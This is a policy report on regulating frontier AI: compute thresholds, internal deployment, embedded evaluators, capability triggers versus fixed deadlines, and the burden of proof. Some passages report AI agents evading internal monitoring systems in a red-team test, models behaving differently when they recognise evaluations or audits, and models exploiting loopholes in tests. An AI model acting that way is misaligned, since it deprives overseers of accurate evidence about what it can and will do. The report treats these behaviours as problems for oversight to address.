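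In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The low figure is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not agreed to wait. However, it measures only the postponement. The delay could be worth much more if Anthropic uses the time to fix a real weakness in its security, but otherwise it will have achieved very little.

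### What a count of training operations leaves out

Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training. Bengio and colleagues name two main methods: refining a model for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power when it answers. Refining adds to the training total, so both the EU and the American states count it, but the computing power a model uses to answer does not add to that total.

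In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's and New York's. Developers can also connect an old model to better tools and memory so that it completes long tasks it used to fail. No new duty starts, because the model's training compute stays the same.

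Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill in 2024. He said the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using the model in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also uses compute but imposes lighter duties. OpenAI has since asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules.

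Ansari still defends compute as a simple way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That seems right when crossing the threshold leads mainly to paperwork. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to publish a report about a model that turns out to be harmless. Risky models that fall below the threshold are a harder problem, and some authorities have more power than others to catch them.

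The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A European Commission Q&A page lists some of the grounds, including the results of capability evaluations, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The Commission can also change the criteria and the compute threshold by delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. Both powers depend on somebody noticing the model, so the detection lag returns for systemic-risk models below the compute threshold.

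California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training starts, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, and outsiders can at least estimate it, while a capability test does badly on all three. The department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass.

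### Models at work before anyone outside has seen them

A company can use a new model for months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes why this may be riskier than public use. Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards and comply with any request. The model may be able to read private code, change it and start training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do. Companies also use models to help build their successors, so an unnoticed flaw could carry over. There are also no customers, journalists or outside researchers to spot a problem.

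Kwon and Casper found that the rules cover internal use unevenly. In the EU, a provider's detailed report on a model is due when the provider puts the model on the market. Until then, the main document is a general description of the company's safety methods. The American state laws explicitly mention internal use and require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but they don't define "extensively". The quarterly summaries contain conclusions without the underlying test data, and nobody independent checks them.

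Suppose a company starts using a new model on 4 January 2027 to write code for its successor, and sends its summary on 31 March. By then the model has been in use for 12 weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this gap by giving testers time before the model can speed up the company's own research. Two weeks is short for a test like the invented biology trial, and Anthropic has promised the wait only as an experiment, but neither state law requires any wait.

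Outside evaluators working inside the companies may do more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

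Some evidence already suggests that such access is useful. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by one of its researchers and another from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models. A quarterly summary would not have revealed these gaps, because it would have described the monitoring as OpenAI understood it. The comparison with bank examiners is limited, however, because a bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, while Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in by agreement.

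### Failed tests and false reassurance

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. Suppose it succeeds at a hacking task in 5 per cent of attempts, and testers give it ten attempts. The chance that it fails all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the testers will probably record that it can't do the task. An attacker who runs it 100 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one success. Better instructions or tools may also raise the model's success rate after the test.

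Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations, and conclude that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure then stops working as a remedy, because a regulator who sees every test result, and even the model's weights and training logs, may still not know what the model would do outside the tests. Rost hypothesises more broadly that oversight weakens as models overtake their overseers, based on one analyst's ratings of six cases.

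Embedded evaluators face the same difficulty, but they can watch a model do ordinary work for weeks, when it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested. Precautionary activation also helps, because the company doesn't have to prove the danger first. It helps less if a model's poor results convince the company that it has ruled the danger out.

### Thresholds that the companies write themselves

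SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a company to follow its own framework. In New York, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company that has just reached $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The larger problem is that a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. For example, a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to breach than a promise not to release a model until its filter blocks 99 per cent of the company's test requests.

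A company may also change its framework. In both states it must publish a material change within 30 days, with a justification, but it doesn't need permission. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier law, defends this general approach. It argues that detailed rules cannot keep up with AI, so lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to disclose what they do. The public will learn when a company weakens a promise, and customers, investors or lawmakers can react, but the notice may come up to a month after the change. By then the company may have released the model that the old promise would have held back.

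Outside audits would make it harder for companies to follow a framework only on paper. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, that date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Under the enacted law, companies only have to describe how they use outside assessors. In September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, under which California will set criteria for independent verifiers and register AI auditors by 1 January 2029. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected to California building its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

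Officials in both states may go beyond transparency. New York's AI office can add reporting requirements by rule, and Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reported. On 18 September Newsom ordered Californian agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later the state announced its next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If those standards include capability thresholds, a Californian developer will no longer be able to relax the thresholds by changing what it publishes on its own website.

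## Fixed dates and capability triggers compared for frontier AI

If California adds capability thresholds to its safety standards, it will have to decide whether developers may wait to prepare until a model crosses one, or must finish preparing by a set date regardless of what their models can do by then.

A fixed date is easier to plan for than a capability trigger. A company can put the work in next year's budget and write it into contracts with suppliers, and a supervisor can check on the day whether the company has finished. For the AI Act, the industry group CCIA Europe and the European Parliament's committees both preferred fixed dates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, argues that developers prepare better if they know early that a rule will cover them, but that they can measure a model's capabilities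 only after building it and its effects on the public only after releasing it.

To set a fixed date, supervisors have to guess when a capability will arrive. If it arrives early, the safeguards are missing, and if it never arrives, companies have paid for safeguards they didn't need. OpenAI has asked Congress for capability-based rules. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) also favours "if-then" triggers, which tighten controls automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear, because a fixed rule soon stops matching a technology that improves in several ways. Xavier's framework is untested and is meant for public bodies that use AI, but the argument applies to developers too.

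Capability triggers can also reward bad behaviour. Mehta (2026) warns in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that if strict duties start at a known milestone, companies may race to cross it sooner or conceal their progress.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to describe the trade-off. A regulator can cap the monthly risk that people lose control of AI and let development take as long as needed to stay under the cap. Or the regulator can fix how companies divide their computing power, which makes the dates of new capabilities predictable but lets the risk vary. The outcome depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's main scenario, the cap delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. These figures rest on forecasters' judgments, but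 they show how strongly a company could object to a rule that sets no date.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows or wants. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway, which matters because firms that expect a rule to change have a reason to wait. The model assumes that the company cannot break the cap, and it leaves out competition between developers because it has only one company.

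### A capability that could arrive at any time in two years

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Unlike in the first section's model, the date the risk arrives is uncertain. Suppose an AI model capable of a dangerous kind of cyberattack will appear between month 6 and month 30, with every moment equally likely. A supervisor needs three months to confirm the capability, and companies need nine months to build the safeguard.

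If companies start work only when the supervisor confirms the capability, the exposure time is always 12 months. Now suppose that the safeguard is due in month 18 instead. Half the time, the capability arrives before then, on average six months before, so the average exposure over all cases is 3 months. In the other half, the safeguard is ready before anyone needs it, which also averages 3 months over all cases. For any date D between months 6 and 30,

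Average exposure = (D − 6)² / 48

Average time ready early = (30 − D)² / 48

The trigger does badly here because companies begin nine months of work only after the danger has arrived. If they build most of the safeguard in advance and need only one month to switch it on, the exposure falls to 4 months. It falls further if the safeguard is due 4 months after the capability arrives or in month 18, whichever comes first. The exposure is then 4 months for arrivals before month 14, an average of 2 months for arrivals between months 14 and 18, and zero for later arrivals, which gives an overall average of about 1.7 months.

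| Fixed date | Average exposure with the date alone | Average exposure with the date or the prepared trigger, whichever comes first | Average time ready early under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0.8 months | 0.7 months | 6.8 months |
| Month 18 | 3 months | 1.7 months | 3 months |
| Month 24 | 6.8 months | 2.7 months | 0.8 months |
| Month 30 | 12 months | 3.7 months | None |

On average exposure alone, the prepared trigger beats any fixed date after about month 20. If confirming the capability takes six months instead of three, the trigger leaves 7 months of exposure and beats only dates after about month 24. If confirmation takes one month, the trigger leaves 2 months of exposure and beats any date after about month 16. The unprepared trigger never beats a date in this range. Adding it to a month-18 date changes nothing, because even if the capability arrives in month 6, the trigger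 would bring protection only in month 18.

The ranking also depends on how bad it is to be early. If a month of early protection is half as bad as a month of exposure, the best single date is month 14, and it ties with the prepared trigger. If being early is worse than that, the trigger does better. This comparison leaves out what companies spend on preparation.

The worst cases differ more than the averages. A month-18 date leaves 12 months of exposure if the capability arrives in month 6, while the prepared trigger never leaves more than 4 months, provided the tests work. If the tests miss the capability, a trigger alone leaves people exposed until somebody notices. Adding the date limits the exposure to 12 months. With both in place, average exposure rises only from 1.7 months to 2 even if the tests miss one capability in four.

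A three-month detection lag is plausible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one round of its tests typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that it doesn't test every notable model. Publication can take longer, as when METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but published them on 9 November, 47 days later. A supervisor who relied on published results would still have to check them and hear the company's objections.

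### How far models move in 4, 12 and 24 months

The most useful recent measurements concern hacking and software. Testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for cyber tasks (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, The Decoder reported. For software tasks, METR (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024.

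The table shows how much longer the tasks become during a transition period if each trend continues.

| Trend | Doubling time | After 4 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| METR, software, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 1.6 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |
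| AISI, cyber, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 1.8 times | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| METR, software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 1.9 times | 7.2 times | 52 times |

AISI's two estimates differ little over four months, the period the ECB gave banks for their plans, but over 24 months they differ so much that a supervisor can hardly know what kind of attacker the finished safeguard will face. A supervisor who set a two-year deadline in November 2025 would have expected the tasks AI can complete to become eight times as long in that time. By February, the supervisor would have expected them to become 34 times as long over two years. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends.

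A model that completes tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and AISI cannot tell from them when models will reach a particular threshold. Broader measures also show steadier growth. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, models gain about 5 points in four months and 28 in two years. For comparison, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores about 10 points higher than its o1-mini, from September 2024.

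AI progress is slower on tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 12-month period that is too long for a safeguard against hacking could therefore be reasonable for a risk that depends on good judgment.

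Growth can also speed up during the transition. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but was unsure why. If the whole frontier sped up as much, Epoch AI's index would rise by about 27 points in a year instead of 14.

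Capabilities also spread to models anyone can download, which trail the best closed models in cyber capability by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the invented example, protection arrives after 12 months under the unprepared trigger, so anyone with enough computing power might have the capability for the last five or six months of that wait. Under the prepared trigger, protection arrives after four months, when a few companies can probably still control who uses their models.

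### Earlier warnings and regular reviews

Adding a date to a trigger limits the damage from a missed test. A supervisor can also set a warning threshold below the dangerous level, so that companies begin work before the danger arrives. The right level depends on the growth rate and on the total time needed for detection and compliance:

Warning level = dangerous level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

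Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If detection and compliance together take 12 months, the warning must come when models can complete tasks of about 1.4 hours. If companies have prepared and need only four months, it can come at 4.4 hours. Preparation also reduces the effect of a wrong growth estimate. If task length actually doubles every eight months, a warning at 1.4 hours would put protections in place more than eight months before the danger begins, compared with less than three months for a warning at 4.4 hours. Current tests also measure ability on tasks of a few hours much better than on tasks of several days.

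Companies already use early-warning alerts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off these alerts.

A threshold can go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds because they are objective and can be applied early. But it predicts that better training methods will soon make any fixed number obsolete, and calls for regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly. Bommasani and colleagues go further and recommend a way to replace the measure altogether. Like Ansari, they see training compute as at most a first filter.

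Xavier suggests quarterly or half-yearly reviews. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 between quarterly reviews, 2.4 between half-yearly reviews and nearly six between annual ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids some of this work by defining frontier AI as any system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps up with progress without revision, but a dangerous model stops qualifying once the best systems are more than a year ahead, even though it is as capable as before.

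### Bank buffers adapted to AI

Under the international Basel standards, supervisors can make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast and let them release it when lending slows. Mehta proposes an equivalent for the AI systems that companies use internally. Controls would tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods.

A Capability Surge Index would guide the decision. It tracks the recent growth of a score added up across the most important AI companies, along with results on standard tests and any crossings of declared danger thresholds. The score for each model is

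Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. In Mehta's invented example, a research agent took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10^25, which is below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper figures, which give 6.4 × 10^25, so the agent faces the strictest controls only because the company's disclosure was incomplete.

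Two other measures cover how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure and how thoroughly people have tested it. Hours of testing count for less if the testers work for the company or have limited access. In the example, 1,680 hours count as 588, below the required 1,000. The company must then stop the agent from changing production software until an independent audit, and may not give it more users or tools.

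Companies and outside testers would supply the figures, and a government coordinator would combine them into an index. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau receive the reports and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, do the technical work. Neither can currently require companies to report. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide not to tighten controls. But if a model crossed a declared danger threshold, controls could tighten at once.

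Nobody has tried the system, and its weights and thresholds are placeholders. The main score also measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous AI system, which always scores 1. If every leading company doubled its agents' autonomy without using more training compute, the score would stay the same, and the coordinator would have to detect the change from the index's other inputs.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) objects more broadly to borrowing oversight methods from other fields, where they were developed for slower, mostly reversible risks. Mehta concedes much of this. A central bank can lend to banks when their buffers fail, but no authority has a comparable remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread.

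### Permissions that expire

When a permission expires, the company has to act to keep it, so a supervisor doesn't have to notice a problem first. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a record in which a company describes its AI system, the mix of tasks it handles and its maximum failure rate. The record lapses when the system has completed a set number of tasks, when the company changes the system, or when monitoring raises an alarm. A fallback, such as human staff, then takes over. American airworthiness certificates already work somewhat like this, since they stay valid only while the aircraft's maintenance follows the rules. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Under the Act, certificates from outside assessors also expire after at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, but a provider's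 own assessment has no expiry date.

Suppose a company claims that its system fails in less than 5 per cent of tasks. In deVadoss's standard audit, an independent auditor checks 400 tasks and accepts the claim if no more than 11 failed. The limit is set below 20, which is 5 per cent of 400, because a system that fails too often could still do well in the sample by luck. The regulator decides how much risk of a wrong approval to accept. App stores, cloud companies and insurers could then refuse to deal with a system that has no valid record.

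The auditor picks the tasks secretly from the system's real work, because AI systems can behave better when they detect a test. deVadoss simulated a system that failed 6 per cent of tasks, but failed 60 per cent less often when it detected an audit. It passed 74 per cent of ordinary audits and 0.2 per cent of secret ones.

All the evidence comes from simulations like this, and deVadoss tested no real AI system. The method also suits common, moderate failures better than rare disasters. Even if all 400 tasks go well, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.9 per cent, which offers little reassurance if one failure could kill people. Counting tasks also ties renewal to how much the company uses the system, but attackers' tools improve even while the system is idle. A record meant to protect against attackers would therefore need an expiry date as well.

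### Who should have to prove what

Suppose a duty starts when a model can complete eight-hour hacking tasks. Tests give a best estimate of five hours, but the true figure could be anywhere from three to eleven. Because that range extends on both sides of eight, neither the supervisor nor the company can prove whether the model has crossed the threshold. The duty therefore starts only if the burden of proof is on the company. The company can then pay for more tests, and the duty ends if these narrow the range to between four and seven hours.

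Capability estimates for the best models usually span wide ranges. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and recent models completed nearly all the long tasks, so AISI could not tell how much more they could do. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If supervisors carry the burden of proof, the rules will become harder to apply as models become more capable.

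The company is better placed to bear the burden of uncertainty, since it controls the model, can pay for the tests and profits from the release. Mehta scores a secretive company at the unfavourable end of the range, and deVadoss's auditor leaves a margin against the company. Gan argues that a regulator's guarantee must hold for every level of safety productivity it cannot rule out. Better evidence therefore reduces the loss to customers. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out productivity only below 69 per cent of the assumed level can guarantee both the risk cap and the development deadline, but customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator can rule out anything below the assumed level itself, customers lose 4.1 per cent.

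The objection is that no company can prove a model safe, because testing cannot show that it will never do something harmful. If the supervisor demands complete proof, a useful model may never be released, and people would lose its benefits. deVadoss points out that if an authority counts only an AI system's failures and ignores the drawbacks of the fallback, withdrawing the system always looks like an improvement. A hospital that switches off a diagnostic system will report no further errors from it, even if patients now wait twice as long for a result.

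The burden of proof should therefore depend on how much damage a false alarm would do, as with early indicators for banks, and on whether the harm the requirement would prevent is reversible. A duty that only requires a company to prepare a safeguard or admit an outside tester should start whenever the company cannot rule out the capability. An order to withdraw a model that hospitals already depend on should need stronger evidence, unless the harm it would prevent is irreversible. In either case, the supervisor should announce beforehand which test results would lift the requirement, so that a company paying for more evidence knows when it has enough.
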